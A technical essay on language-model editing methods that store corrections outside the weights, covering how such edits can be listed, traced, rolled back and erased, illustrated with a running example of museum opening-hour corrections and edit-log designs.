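# Inspecting, tracing and undoing model edits stored outside the weights

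## What a stored edit is and what undoing it means

Model editing corrects particular answers of a trained language model without retraining it. Each edit is meant to make the model give a new answer to one question and its rewordings. Some methods write the edit into the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training. Others leave the weights unchanged and put each edit in an edit store, a separate component that the system consults when a question arrives. Because the original model stays intact, researchers who build these stores tend to describe their edits as easy to inspect and undo. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "undoing" an edit means, and the idea has several meanings in the literature.

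Deployed models need correcting in ordinary use. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) lists three common faults: models make things up, they repeat biases, and their facts go out of date. Some of these faults cannot wait for the next round of training, and retraining is too expensive for a small fix such as correcting a museum's opening hours. According to the paper, training LLaMA, Meta's language model, took 21 days on 2,048 processors and cost more than $2.4 million.

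Take, then, a visitor-information service whose model answers "11:00" to every question about when a certain museum, or anything in it, opens. The operator makes three edits:

- Edit 1: "When does the museum open?" Answer: 10:00.
- Edit 2: "From what time can visitors enter the museum?" Answer: 10:00.
- Edit 3: "When does the museum café open?" Answer: 09:00.

Edit 2 rewords edit 1 and gives the same answer. Perhaps a second staff member filed it without knowing about edit 1. Edit 3 looks much like the other two but gives a different answer.

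### Two places for a correction

In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) sort editing methods into four families. Two change the weights, either by locating the parameters thought to hold a fact or by training a second network to predict the right change. The other two leave the existing weights unchanged and either add new parameters beside them or keep an external memory of texts, embeddings, hidden states or small models. An edit in the weights requires no extra computation when the model answers, but its effects tend to spread. Ren and colleagues found that weight editing consistently damaged core abilities, while a simple baseline that retrieved the new facts as text did better under every condition they tried.

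*ManiEdit* (2026) lists three drawbacks of edit stores. They depend on accurate retrieval, have trouble with reworded questions, and need more storage and computation as the number of edits grows. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) mentions better traceability as an advantage, and *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) mentions reversible editing. These two remarks come from surveys of earlier work, not from tests.

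### Three kinds of store

The simplest kind of store holds text. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SERAC, which keeps every edit as the words the user supplied, at about 3 kilobytes each. When a question arrives, a small scope classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit applies to it. If the highest estimate reaches 0.5, SERAC passes that one edit and the question to a second model, the counterfactual model, which answers as though the edit were true. Otherwise the base model answers as usual. Newer systems mostly drop the second model and put the text into the base model's own prompt. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes one such system, LightEdit, in which a search fetches the nearest stored facts, a classifier removes the irrelevant ones,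 and the model reads the rest alongside the question. LightEdit also lowers the probability of the first token of the old answer, so that the model does not fall back on what it learned in training. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes adding an edit to such a store as "a simple memory-write operation". In its own method, which is for models that read images as well as text, each record contains the correction, a summary of the image and a set of worked demonstrations.

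A codebook works inside the model. GRACE, by Hartvigsen and colleagues, attaches one to a single layer. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the hidden state (the vector that represents the input at that point in the network) produced by the edited question. The value is a second vector, which GRACE trains until the model gives the wanted answer. For a new question, GRACE measures the distance from its hidden state to the nearest key and replaces the layer's output with that key's value only if the distance is within the radius. GRACE adds, widens and splits entries as edits come in, so entries and edits do not match one to one. In one experiment, 1,000 edits to a question-answering model ended up in 137 keys, about seven edits per key. Two edits could easily share a key, and someone inspecting the vectors could not tell that there had been two.

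The third kind of store is a bank of adapters, small trained modules that the system switches on for some inputs. Most are low-rank (LoRA) modules. Where a layer computes W₀x from its input x, a LoRA module adds BAx, where B and A are narrow matrices with far fewer entries than W₀. *MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trains one block of LoRA parameters for each batch of edits and keeps an index of keys that point to the blocks. A question that falls within the radius of a cluster of keys activates the block of the closest key. Any other question gets a block of zeros, which leaves the base model's answer unchanged. If the museum's operator submitted all three edits in one batch, they would share a block. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called SoLA, which gives each edit its own module and freezes the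 module and its key after training. To undo an edit, the operator deletes its key.

### What an edit should achieve

Write f for the base model, f* for the edited one, and suppose an edit pairs question x with new answer y. Researchers usually ask for three things:

- success, also called reliability: f*(x) = y;
- carrying over to rewordings, also called generality or generalization: f*(x′) = y for any x′ that asks the same thing as x;
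- leaving other answers alone, or locality: f*(u) = f(u) for any unrelated question u.

*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) gives much the same list and notes that the formal details vary from paper to paper. Ren and colleagues add portability, which means using the new fact in further reasoning, such as answering the same question in reverse.

All of this assumes that related questions can be told apart from unrelated ones. Mitchell and colleagues call the set of inputs whose correct answer an edit changes the edit's scope, and they tested SERAC's classifier on cases close to the boundary. The café question would be such a case for edit 1, because it uses nearly the same words but falls outside the scope. On a hard question-answering set, the classifier correctly judged 96.7% of the similar questions outside the scope, but only 85.5% of the difficult questions inside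 it. In fact-checking, where a claim may differ from the edit by a single number, it correctly judged 70.6% of the similar claims outside the scope.

The aims can also conflict. A store that hardly ever changes an answer can score perfectly on locality. When Jung and colleagues ran GRACE on zsRE, a standard question-answering dataset, its locality was 100%, but it gave the intended answer to only 28.51% of edited questions, against 28.45% for the model with no edits. Hartvigsen and colleagues had reported an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 0.96 for retained edits on the same dataset with a much smaller model. How well a store meets these aims evidently depends on the model and the set-up. If an edit never changed the model's answers, a later rollback will appear to succeed because there was no change to undo.

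When a model is edited many times, new edits must also leave earlier ones working. Locality does not cover this, because it compares the edited model's answers to unrelated questions with the original model's answers. Edit 3, for example, was meant to replace the original model's answer of 11:00, so returning to that answer would mean the edit had stopped working.

### Listing, attribution, rollback and erasure

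These aims concern an edit while it is in place. An operator who wants to inspect or remove edits has four separate jobs to do, which papers often conflate.

Listing means producing every edit currently in force, with its question and answer. The operator can print all three museum edits from a text store. A codebook holds keys, values and radii instead, and the operator cannot recover a list of 1,000 corrections from 137 keys. Hartvigsen and colleagues are right that a codebook is easier to examine than altered weights, since one can detach it and see which inputs each key captures. A record of who asked for what has to come from a separate edit log.

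Attribution means finding which edit caused a given answer. The retrieval step shows which entry the system fetched, but this doesn't always identify the cause. The entry may contain several edits, or the base model might have given the same answer without it. When edits are supplied as text in a prompt, the model may also ignore them. Mitchell and colleagues cite this as a known failing of earlier retrieval systems, and they trained their counterfactual model to avoid it.

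Rollback means removing an edit's effect on the model's answers. Hartvigsen and colleagues write that with a detachable codebook "edits can easily be undone". To show this advantage, they track how keys and radii change over 1,000 edits, but they don't remove any of the edits.

Erasure goes further and makes the content of a removed edit unrecoverable. Deleting a key in SoLA stops the system from loading the matching module. Unless someone also deletes the module, the parameters trained on that edit stay on the disk, and anyone who restores the key can reactivate the edit. This is convenient for an operator who wants to reverse a mistaken rollback, but it is a serious defect if the operator has promised a customer that a piece of personal information is gone.

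### Three standards for a rollback

The easiest standard to check is that *the old answer returns* on the edited question. Luo and colleagues use it to illustrate rollback in SoLA. They delete the keys for four of five edited zsRE questions, and those four return to the base model's wrong answers (the star Nu Cancri is again placed in the constellation Hydra), while the fifth keeps its corrected answer. The illustration covers only the wording that they edited, not rewordings, neighbouring edits, or questions that nobody thought to ask.

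A stricter standard compares the whole system with one that never had the edit. Let E be the edits made so far, in order, and e the one to remove. The *never-inserted standard* is then:

Delete(Store(E), e) behaves like Store(E without e), on every query.

The idea has a history in machine unlearning, the study of how to remove training data from a trained model. The benchmark in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) is a model retrained from scratch without the data point to be removed. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) gives the exact version, which it credits to work from 2019, and requires the unlearned model to have the same probability distribution as a retrained one. The definition uses distributions because training involves chance. Codebook values and adapters also start from random numbers, so two faithful builds of one store can differ slightly in their vectors, and "behaves like" cannot mean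 identical files. Outside machine learning, *Baseline* (2025), a work on versioning data, defines selective undo in nearly the same terms, as what "would have happened" without the operation but with all the later ones.

SERAC's store meets the never-inserted standard with almost no extra work. Mitchell and colleagues point out that adding edits one at a time gives the same system as adding them together, because the store appends them. Deleting an entry therefore leaves the list that would have existed without it. GRACE doesn't guarantee this, since it may shrink an entry's radius when a nearby edit has a different answer. Suppose edit 3 shrank the radius of edit 1. When the operator deletes edit 3's entry, the café question goes back to its old answer, 11:00. But a loose rewording of the museum question, which edit 1 used to cover, may now fall outside the smaller radius and also get 11:00.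 It would have got 10:00 if edit 3 had never existed.

The last standard is that *the content is erased* from the store and from every copy or record derived from it. Test questions cannot establish this, because the model gives the same answers whether an entry has been deactivated or destroyed.

### When the standards disagree

The duplicate in the museum example shows how a working system can meet one standard and fail another. The operator removes edit 1 and asks, "When does the museum open?" Edit 2 is still in the store, so the system answers 10:00 if that edit carries over to rewordings as it should. The rollback fails the first standard, since the old answer was 11:00, but meets the never-inserted standard, since a system whose store had only ever held edits 2 and 3 would also answer 10:00.

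*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) describes the same gap for training data. A model retrained without an example may still get it right by generalizing from the others, so the formal definition requires removing only the effect of the deleted example. *Baseline* has an equivalent rule for stored data, under which undoing a write should change nothing if there are later writes to the same place.

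Research on edits in the weights tends to take the opposite view. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, want to restore the model's pre-edit behaviour on the selected facts and leave the remaining edits unchanged. They distinguish reversal from unlearning because reversal also restores the original answer. The two goals are compatible enough for separate facts, but they conflict for edits 1 and 2, because no system can answer 11:00 to the museum question and also let edit 2 carry over to it.

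The right standard depends on why the operator wanted to remove edit 1. If edit 1 was clutter, 10:00 is the right answer, and a filter that forced the reply back to 11:00 would make the reply wrong. If 10:00 was false, removing edit 1 fixed nothing, and testing whether the old answer has returned would reveal this. The duplicate also limits erasure, because even if the operator destroys every copy of edit 1, anyone who reads edit 2 will still learn the opening time.

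## Recording edits so that they can be listed

The museum's operator will notice that edit 2 repeats edit 1 only if the two appear side by side in a list. A text store is already such a list, but with a codebook or a bank of adapters, someone has to keep one separately.

### What opening a store shows

The duplicate would be obvious in SERAC's file of three short lines, but the file would not show who filed each correction, when, on what evidence, or what the model answered before it.

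A GRACE codebook is stored as arrays of numbers. On the small T5 model that Hartvigsen and colleagues edited, a key has 1,024 numbers, a value has 512, and the radius is a single number. A new entry also includes the edit's target answer as a label, which GRACE uses to check whether later edits nearby agree with it. The operator could therefore recover "10:00" and "09:00" from the museum's codebook, but not the questions, because GRACE computes keys from questions and has no step that turns a key back into words. Someone who guesses a question can confirm it by running it through the model and checking whether it matches a key, but this doesn't produce a list of the edited questions.

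An adapter bank is even harder to read. SoLA, the system by Luo and colleagues, stores pairs of narrow matrices and a table that links keys to module numbers. Each key is the hidden state of the last token of an edited question. The table shows how many modules there are and which keys lead to each, but an operator can learn what a module does only by running questions through it. SoLA has one module per edit, but Luo and colleagues define an edit as a task that may contain several question-answer pairs. Each pair gets its own key, and all the pairs in a task train the same module.

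MELO's index changes during editing because new edits move the cluster centres. Luo and colleagues, who were proposing a rival system, ran MELO on a set of court documents and counted how often it retrieved a different module for an input from the one it had assigned during editing. These mismatches increased as the centres moved more often, and accuracy fell on both edited and unedited documents. Luo and colleagues could find the mismatches only by comparing the final index with a record of the original assignments, so an operator with the index alone could not tell that an edit had lost its module.

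### Entries and edits do not match one to one

Counting the entries in a codebook does not give the number of edits either. Hartvigsen and colleagues report these totals for three tasks:

| Task | Edits | Keys | Edits per key | Starting radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (zsRE) | 1,000 | 137 | 7.30 | 0.5 |
| Classifying court documents | 381 | 252 | 1.51 | 1.0 |
| Replacing false sentences in biographies | 1,392 | 1,341 | 1.04 | 1.0 |

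(An appendix to the same paper puts the court edits at 375.)

The differences come largely from how often answers repeat. In GRACE, two edits can share a key only if they lie close together and have the same answer, so a codebook needs at least one key per distinct answer. The court documents fall into 11 topics, so 11 keys could in principle have been enough, but the documents are long and varied and seldom lie close together. In the biographies, each correction was a unique sentence, so almost every edit needed a new key.

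The question-answering edits covered 200 questions, each in five wordings, and GRACE stored them under 137 keys. Because there were fewer keys than questions, some keys must contain edits to different questions with the same answer. For example, the edits for a museum and a library that both open at 10:00 could share a key, which is a problem if an operator wants to delete only one of them.

One edit can also change two entries, since GRACE may shrink an old key's radius when it adds a new key nearby. Counting new keys would miss the change to the old one.

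### Probing a codebook with held-out questions

An operator can test what a key and its radius mean by sending questions through the model and noting which ones fall within the radius. Hartvigsen and colleagues did this with T5. They split the rewordings of each zsRE question into an editing set and a held-out set, then made 1,000 edits one at a time. After each edit, they ran the whole held-out set through the model and recorded which key's radius, if any, each question fell within.

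The number of held-out questions per key levelled off overall as editing went on. Some keys kept a steady number, but others gained and lost questions as later edits changed the codebook around them. When a held-out question matched a key, the key usually led to the right answer.

With a starting radius of 0.1, the codebook grew to 547 entries, and 60% of the held-out questions eventually fell within one of them. The other 40% still went to the unedited model, although anyone reading a list of edits would have thought those facts corrected. Larger starting radii gave smaller codebooks whose keys each captured more questions. Some keys captured questions they should not have, and Hartvigsen and colleagues link this to the loss of accuracy on the model's original task.

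The choice of layer also affects how widely a correction applies. In a longer run of 3,000 edits, corrections in the second and fourth blocks generalized well to held-out rewordings, while corrections in the sixth block, at a small radius, did not generalize at all. Two codebooks could therefore contain the same corrections but apply them to very different sets of questions.

This is good evidence that an operator can measure a key's reach, but only for the questions tested. All the held-out questions were rewordings of questions in the editing set, so they cannot show which key would capture a question from outside that set, such as one about the museum's car park.

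### A record for each edit

The missing information has to come from an edit log. Designers of long-term memory systems, which keep an AI agent's notes from one session to the next, face a similar problem, and their proposals are a useful starting point. *MRMS* (2026) records each stored claim's source, time, attribution, scope, confidence level and revision history, so that no update silently overwrites an earlier one. *Eywa* (2026) requires a link from each derived belief to its evidence, and distinguishes corrections and replacements from ordinary facts. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues surveyed 435 works in *Always-On Agents* (2026) and found that researchers had put more work into accumulating and retrieving stored items than into governing or recovering them. They propose asking what source each item came from, when and by what transformation it was produced, and whether its effects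 can be rolled back.

These proposals concern agents' notes. An edit log needs most of the same fields, together with a record of what each edit did to the store. Suppose the museum's operator uses GRACE with a starting radius of 0.5. Edit 1 creates the key K1, the question in edit 2 lies at a distance of 0.6 from K1, and the question in edit 3 lies at 1.4. (The distances, people and dates are invented.) A complete log would look like this:

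| Field | Edit 1 | Edit 2 | Edit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | E1 | E2 | E3 |
| Question | When does the museum open? | From what time can visitors enter the museum? | When does the museum café open? |
| Old answer | 11:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 |
| New answer | 10:00 | 10:00 | 09:00 |
| Source | Museum website | Visitor complaint | Email from café manager |
| Author | Staff member A | Staff member B | Staff member A |
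| Time | 2 March 2026, 09:15 | 9 March 2026, 14:40 | 11 March 2026, 10:05 |
| Entry touched | K1 (new) | K1 (widened) | K1 (narrowed), K2 (new) |
| Previous radius | None | K1: 0.5 | K1: 1.0 |
| New radius | K1: 0.5 | K1: 1.0 | K1: 0.7, K2: 0.7 |
| Edits it replaces | None | None | None |
| Store version after the edit | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Base model and layer | Model 1.0, layer 4 | Model 1.0, layer 4 | Model 1.0, layer 4 |

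The radii follow from GRACE's published procedure. Edit 2's question was outside K1's radius, so the system still answered 11:00. But it was close enough to count as a neighbour and had the same answer as K1, so GRACE increased K1's radius by the starting radius, from 0.5 to 1.0. Because edit 3 was also a neighbour but had a different answer, GRACE set both radii to half the distance between the keys.

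The finished codebook has two entries, labelled 10:00 and 09:00, each with a radius of 0.7. It does not record that there were three edits, or that K1's radius was once 1.0. Suppose a visitor's wording lies 0.8 from K1. After edit 2, the answer would have been 10:00. After edit 3, it is 11:00 again, or 09:00 if the wording falls within K2's radius. With the log, the operator can explain the change.

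The old answer in the log should be the one that the whole system, including the store, gave just before the edit. The operator can always get the base model's answer by switching the store off, but the system's earlier answer is hard to recover once the store has changed. Recording the earlier answer also makes duplicate edits easy to spot. In a text store, for example, edit 1 might already cover the wording in edit 2, and the log entry for edit 2 would then show 10:00 as both the old and the new answer.

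Source and author are separate fields because they help with different mistakes. If the website turns out to be wrong, the operator needs to find every edit that relied on it, whoever entered them. The field for replaced edits depends on what the author knew. Staff member B left it empty because they had never seen E1. If the museum later changes its opening time to 09:30, whoever files that edit should list both E1 and E2 in this field.

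For a text store, the log would record the previous text instead of the previous radius. For MELO, it would need the earlier position of the cluster centre. For GRACE, it would be prudent to also keep the earlier value vector, because the description of training allows an edit to update an existing pair, although the published pseudocode leaves the value unchanged when a key widens.

The model version matters because keys are hidden states of one particular model at one particular layer. The operator can recompute a key from the question with the same model, but after an upgrade the stored keys may no longer match anything. *MRMS* treats the structured record as authoritative and the search vectors as rebuildable from it. The same arrangement makes sense for edits, since an operator can rebuild the codebook from a complete, ordered log but cannot reconstruct the log from the codebook. However,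 a complete log also keeps the content of removed edits, which conflicts with any promise to erase it.

### Overwriting and versioned entries

A separate log is useful only if people keep it consistent with the store. Some memory systems avoid this problem by keeping the history in the store itself. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu et al., 2026) describes how a system can handle a new fact that conflicts with an old one. It can overwrite the old value, mark it inactive but keep it, or preserve both as versions that a user can query. GRACE overwrites its radii. If a text store did the same when the museum's opening time changed to 09:30, the entry for 10:00 would be gone, and an operator who found the change was a mistake would have to look for the old answer in a log or a backup.

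*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes Kumiho, a commercial memory system that Park developed. Kumiho stores each item as a chain of revisions that cannot be altered, with movable tags that point to particular revisions. In Park's example, a team's decision about a software interface goes through three revisions in just over two weeks. The tag "current" points to the third and "initial" to the first. To return to an earlier decision, the team moves "current" to that revision.

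Kumiho also records every movement of a tag, which is more informative than the dates of revisions. Suppose the operator changes 10:00 to 09:30 on Monday and moves the tag back to the 10:00 revision on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the 09:30 revision still has the latest date, but the tag history shows that 10:00 is in force. An operator can also mark a whole item as deprecated, which hides it from the agent's ordinary searches but keeps it available for an audit.

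How much is stored in one item affects how selectively edits can be undone. By default, a new revision in Kumiho replaces the whole content of an item. If the operator put all the museum's opening times in one item, moving the tag back to undo a change to the café's hours would also undo any later changes to the others. Park also allows storing one belief per item, which is what an edit store should do.

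Versioning does not prevent duplicates. A person or the agent still has to identify the item that a new fact revises, and Park concedes that statements with the same meaning may be stored in different forms. If edits 1 and 2 become separate items, moving the tag on one leaves the other current. Park reports that Kumiho passed all 49 scenarios in an automated test of its revision rules, which is evidence that the store follows those rules. However, the tests came from the system's developer and checked the store's operations, not whether a language model's answers change when a tag moves.

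A codebook could have versions too. K1 would then have three revisions, with radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.7, and each would take up 1,537 numbers on T5 if the store copied the whole entry. However, the operator could not change the radii of K1 and K2 independently, because the keys are only 1.4 apart. Moving K1 back to 1.0 while K2 remained at 0.7 would make their ranges overlap.

### What a complete log leaves out

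Even a perfect log covers only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Before any editing, the T5 model scored an F1 of 0.72 on a sample of the questions it had been trained to answer and 0.31 on the zsRE questions, so many unreported errors can remain even after a long list of corrections. If a visitor asks when the museum shop opens and gets 11:00, the operator will find no matching edit. The answer comes from the base model, and the lack of an edit is not evidence that it is right.

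The log also records only one wording for each edit, while the entry applies to a whole region of inputs. K1's radius of 0.7 is a distance in a 1,024-dimensional space, and nobody can list every question that falls within it. The operator can sample the region by keeping a fixed set of test questions and recording which key each one matches after every change. Text stores have the same gap, since retraining SERAC's scope classifier could change which inputs an edit applies to without changing the stored text. The store version in the log should therefore include the version of the classifier or search system.

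A reader of the log may also overestimate what an edit changed. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, correcting a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID leaves its answer about the second-to-last pandemic unchanged, because GRACE edits each behaviour in isolation. Likewise, the museum's log may show an opening time of 10:00 while the system still answers that the museum is closed at 10:30.

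## Tracing an answer to the edit that caused it

The edit log records changes to the store. When a visitor complains about a wrong opening time, the operator also needs a record of what the store did with that visitor's question. Every kind of store can produce such a trace while the model is answering, but the entry the system fetched did not always cause the answer.

### What each store can record

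For GRACE, a trace needs to record the nearest key, its distance from the question's hidden state, its radius when the question was asked, and whether the key's value replaced the hidden state. It should also record which tokens received the value, because Hartvigsen and colleagues copy it to every token in classification tasks but apply it only to the last token of the prompt in models that generate text.

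Such a trace identifies the entry but not always the edit, since edits 1 and 2 share the key K1. Suppose a visitor asks, "When can I get into the museum?", and the system answers 10:00 because the question lies 0.6 from K1, within its radius of 0.7. That answer depended on edit 2. Without it, K1 would have kept its first radius of 0.5, and edit 3, at a distance of 1.4, would have been too far away to count as a neighbour. K1's radius would still be 0.5 today, and the visitor would have got 11:00. A reader of the trace would probably credit edit 1 instead, because GRACE made K1 from the question in that edit. Edit 2 has no key of its own, so the operator can work out its role only by reading the trace together with the edit log.

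SERAC's trace is easier to read because SERAC stores its edits as sentences and uses only one at a time. The trace needs to record the highest scope score, the edit with that score, and which of the two models answered. An operator can then tell whether the system chose the wrong edit or misread the right one. On the hard question-answering set, Mitchell and colleagues found that the counterfactual model correctly answered 98.7% of the difficult questions inside an edit's scope, so most failures there came from the scope classifier. On similar questions outside the scope, which the base model should answer, the counterfactual model was right only 4.2% of the time. Logging every other edit that scores at least 0.5 also helps. Edits 1 and 2 might score 0.97 and 0.94 on the museum question, and if the trace recorded only edit 1, an operator who deleted it would not know that edit 2 would then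 apply.

If the system puts retrieved text into the base model's prompt, the trace should include every retrieved entry, its search score, and the exact prompt. For LightEdit, it should also show which entries the filter removed and how far the system lowered the probability of the old answer's first token, since lowering it could change the answer even if the retrieved text had no effect.

### Adapter banks and MELO's routing errors

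MELO first finds the cluster whose centre is nearest to the question's hidden state, then looks for the closest key inside that cluster. A trace should record the cluster, the position of its centre, the distance, the radius, the key and the block number. The block number may still not narrow the search much. In an example from Yu and colleagues, 1,000 edits in batches of 100 produce ten blocks of 100 edits each.

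A cluster's centre is the average of its keys, so it moves when a new edit joins, while the hidden state of an earlier edited question stays the same. After enough moves, another cluster's centre may be closer to that question. MELO will then load a block trained on different edits, or no block if the question is outside the other cluster's radius.

In Luo and colleagues' test on court documents, mismatches rose and accuracy fell as the centres moved more often, which fits this explanation. But the test doesn't isolate the cause, because they varied the number of moves by changing the cluster radius, and Yu and colleagues had already found that a larger radius produces more conflicts between clusters. In a conflict, MELO shrinks the older cluster and drops any edits that now fall outside it, so some of the lost accuracy may come from dropped edits. The errors also seem tolerable at ordinary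 settings. In Luo and colleagues' main comparison, MELO scored 0.96 and 0.92 on the two accuracy measures for court documents, against 0.97 and 0.95 for SoLA.

An operator who uses MELO and keeps an edit log can check for mismatches by rerunning every edited question after each batch. SoLA's keys never move, and it loads a module only if the nearest key is within a fixed distance of 0.01. It checks this at the first edited layer and applies the result to all the others, so one line per question is enough for the trace.

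### Why a retrieved entry may not be the cause

Mitchell and colleagues separated the effect of retrieving an edit from that of using it. They kept SERAC's scope classifier but gave the retrieved edit to the base model instead of the counterfactual model. Traces of the two systems would have shown the same edits. With ten edits in place, SERAC achieved an edit success of 0.986 on ordinary questions and 0.913 on the hard set, compared with 0.487 and 0.278 for the version that prompted the base model. The base model was a T5 with 770 million parameters, and later models make much better use of text in a prompt.

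Models don't always use the passages they are given. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) asked six models 800 questions each, with five retrieved passages per question. When an answer contained a value that also appeared in the passages, usually a date, they replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. If the model gave the false value, it had relied on the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had relied on memory. The test resembles applying a stored correction because in both cases text in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training.

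| Model | Answers from memory | Share of those with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% |

The rates depend on how far the false date was from the true one, and the table covers only changes of 18 to 40 years. With changes of 2 to 5 years, the 7B and 14B Qwen models answered from memory in 4.6% and 8.5% of cases. These rates rose to 16.3% and 17.6% with changes of 120 to 200 years. This suggests that a model is more likely to ignore a correction that is far from what it learned.

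In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, the 14B model gave the value from the passages but added the value it remembered and an objection that the source seemed wrong. The test was not designed to catch this, and the rates above count these cases as answers from the passages. A museum visitor might be told that the notice lists a 10:00 opening but the museum really opens at 11:00. An operator who only checked whether the answer contained "10:00" would count the edit as working.

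An entry may also be unnecessary. Suppose the operator moves the text store to a newer base model that would say the museum opens at 10:00 even without edit 1. The system still fetches the edit, and the trace looks the same as before.

Sometimes an answer depends on several edits, so no single edit caused it. To answer "one hour" to "How long before the museum does the café open?", the model must combine the museum's opening time of 10:00, from edit 1 or 2, with the café's 09:00, from edit 3. SERAC can't do this because it retrieves only one of these edits, but a model with all three in its prompt can.

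### Asking the model for its source

Having the model cite the entry it used may not solve these problems. In the table above, the four larger models cited a passage for at least 89% of the answers they had given from memory. The false value had replaced the original everywhere, so the cited passages contradicted those answers. A standard automatic check, which uses a second model to judge whether a passage supports a claim, did no better than chance at identifying these answers.

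Other researchers have tested whether a citation can be moved without changing the evidence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) introduced the method, which adds a statement from the model's answer to an unrelated document and asks the question again. The model cited the altered document in 116 of 936 cases (12%). Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control. They copied four words of an answer into a passage that the model had retrieved but not cited, and kept the cited passage in place. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set of web questions. Without the four words, it moved in none of these cases. Three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model,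 with rewards for correct answers, did no better overall.

This test shows that a few matching words can be enough to prompt a citation, but it doesn't establish where the original answer came from. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, altered the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and similarly found that its decisions to cite relied heavily on shallow cues such as matching names. Edits 1 and 2 have the same subject and answer, so a citation would be a poor guide to which of them the model had used.

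### Removing an entry and asking again

An operator can test directly whether an entry affected an answer by removing the entry, asking the same question again and comparing the two answers. Random sampling should be off both times, because it could also change the answer.

Comparing probabilities picks up smaller effects. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the usual leave-one-out score for a piece of text cᵢ in a prompt:

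sᵢ = log p(Y | C, X) − log p(Y | C without cᵢ, X)

Here X is the question, Y is the model's original answer, and C is all the retrieved text. If removing edit 3 reduced the probability of "09:00" from 0.90 to 0.03, the edit's score would be log 30, or about 3.4. A score near zero means the model would have been almost as likely to give the same answer without the entry.

The result also depends on whether the operator removes the entry before or after retrieval. Suppose a system fetches only the best match, as SERAC does, and uses edit 1 to answer the museum question. If the operator blocks edit 1 after retrieval, the base model answers 11:00. This shows that the original answer relied on edit 1, but it also makes edit 1 look like the only cause. If the operator instead removes edit 1 from the store and reruns the search, the system finds edit 2 and still answers 10:00. This second test predicts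 the result of a rollback.

In a codebook, switching off K1 tests edits 1 and 2 together, because edit 2 is stored only as a change to K1's radius. To test edit 2 alone, the operator has to build a copy of the codebook from the log, leaving out edit 2.

Leave-one-out is much weaker as a test of whether the model used the text. Abbas and colleagues measured how well its scores distinguished answers based on the passages from answers based on memory. It scored 0.541 to 0.667, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best methods, which compared the model's probabilities at the exact word in dispute with and without the passages, averaged 0.79. Abbas and colleagues considered even these methods too inaccurate to act on, because the comparison measures what information the model had rather than what it used.

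For a text store, the swap test used by Abbas and colleagues is more informative. The operator changes 10:00 in the entry to a marker value such as 10:20 and asks again. If the model answers 10:20, the answer came from the entry, even if the model could have given the right time without it. The operator has to put the marker in every entry that contains the old value. Abbas and colleagues at first left the titles of their passages unchanged, which roughly doubled the measured rate of answers from memory. At the museum, an operator who changed edit 1 but forgot edit 2 could make the same mistake.

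### Two entries with the same answer

Duplicates also defeat leave-one-out. Suppose a text store puts all three museum edits in the prompt, and the operator asks when the museum opens with every possible combination of them:

| Edits in the prompt | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 10:00 |
| 1 and 2 | 10:00 |
| 1 and 3 | 10:00 |
| 2 and 3 | 10:00 |
| 1 | 10:00 |
| 2 | 10:00 |
| 3 | 11:00 |
| None | 11:00 |

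Removing any one edit from the full set doesn't change the answer, so leave-one-out identifies no cause. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* describes a rule that attributes an answer to the model's weights if no leave-one-out score is positive. That rule would give the wrong result here, because the last row shows that the base model doesn't give this answer. The full table shows that the model answers 10:00 if it has edit 1 or edit 2, and that edit 3 is irrelevant. To bring back 11:00, the operator must remove both edit 1 and edit 2.

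Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. The number of runs, including the original answer, grows like this:

| Entries in the prompt | Remove one at a time | Also remove every pair | Test every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,048,576 |

Removing pairs is enough to find a duplicate, but not three entries that all give the same answer. To start with fewer reruns, the operator can use the edit log to group entries by their new answer and remove one group at a time. For the museum, this takes two reruns, one without edits 1 and 2 and one without edit 3. This method would miss entries that support the same answer in different words, such as one that gives 10:00 and another that says the museum opens an hour after the café.

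Researchers have also reduced the computation needed by sampling. ContextCite, as *SelfCite* (2025) describes it, removes random subsets of the text, measures the probability of the original answer each time, and fits a formula in which each piece of text raises or lowers the log-odds of the answer by a fixed amount. The fitting method sets many of these amounts to zero. Suppose the probability of "10:00" is 0.95 in the first six rows of the museum table and 0.05 in the last two. A plain fit to all eight rows would give edits 1 and 2 an equal weight of about 2.9 and edit 3 a weight of zero. This improves on leave-one-out, which gives all three zero. But because the formula only adds weights, it can't represent that either edit is enough by itself, so the operator still needs to check by removing both.

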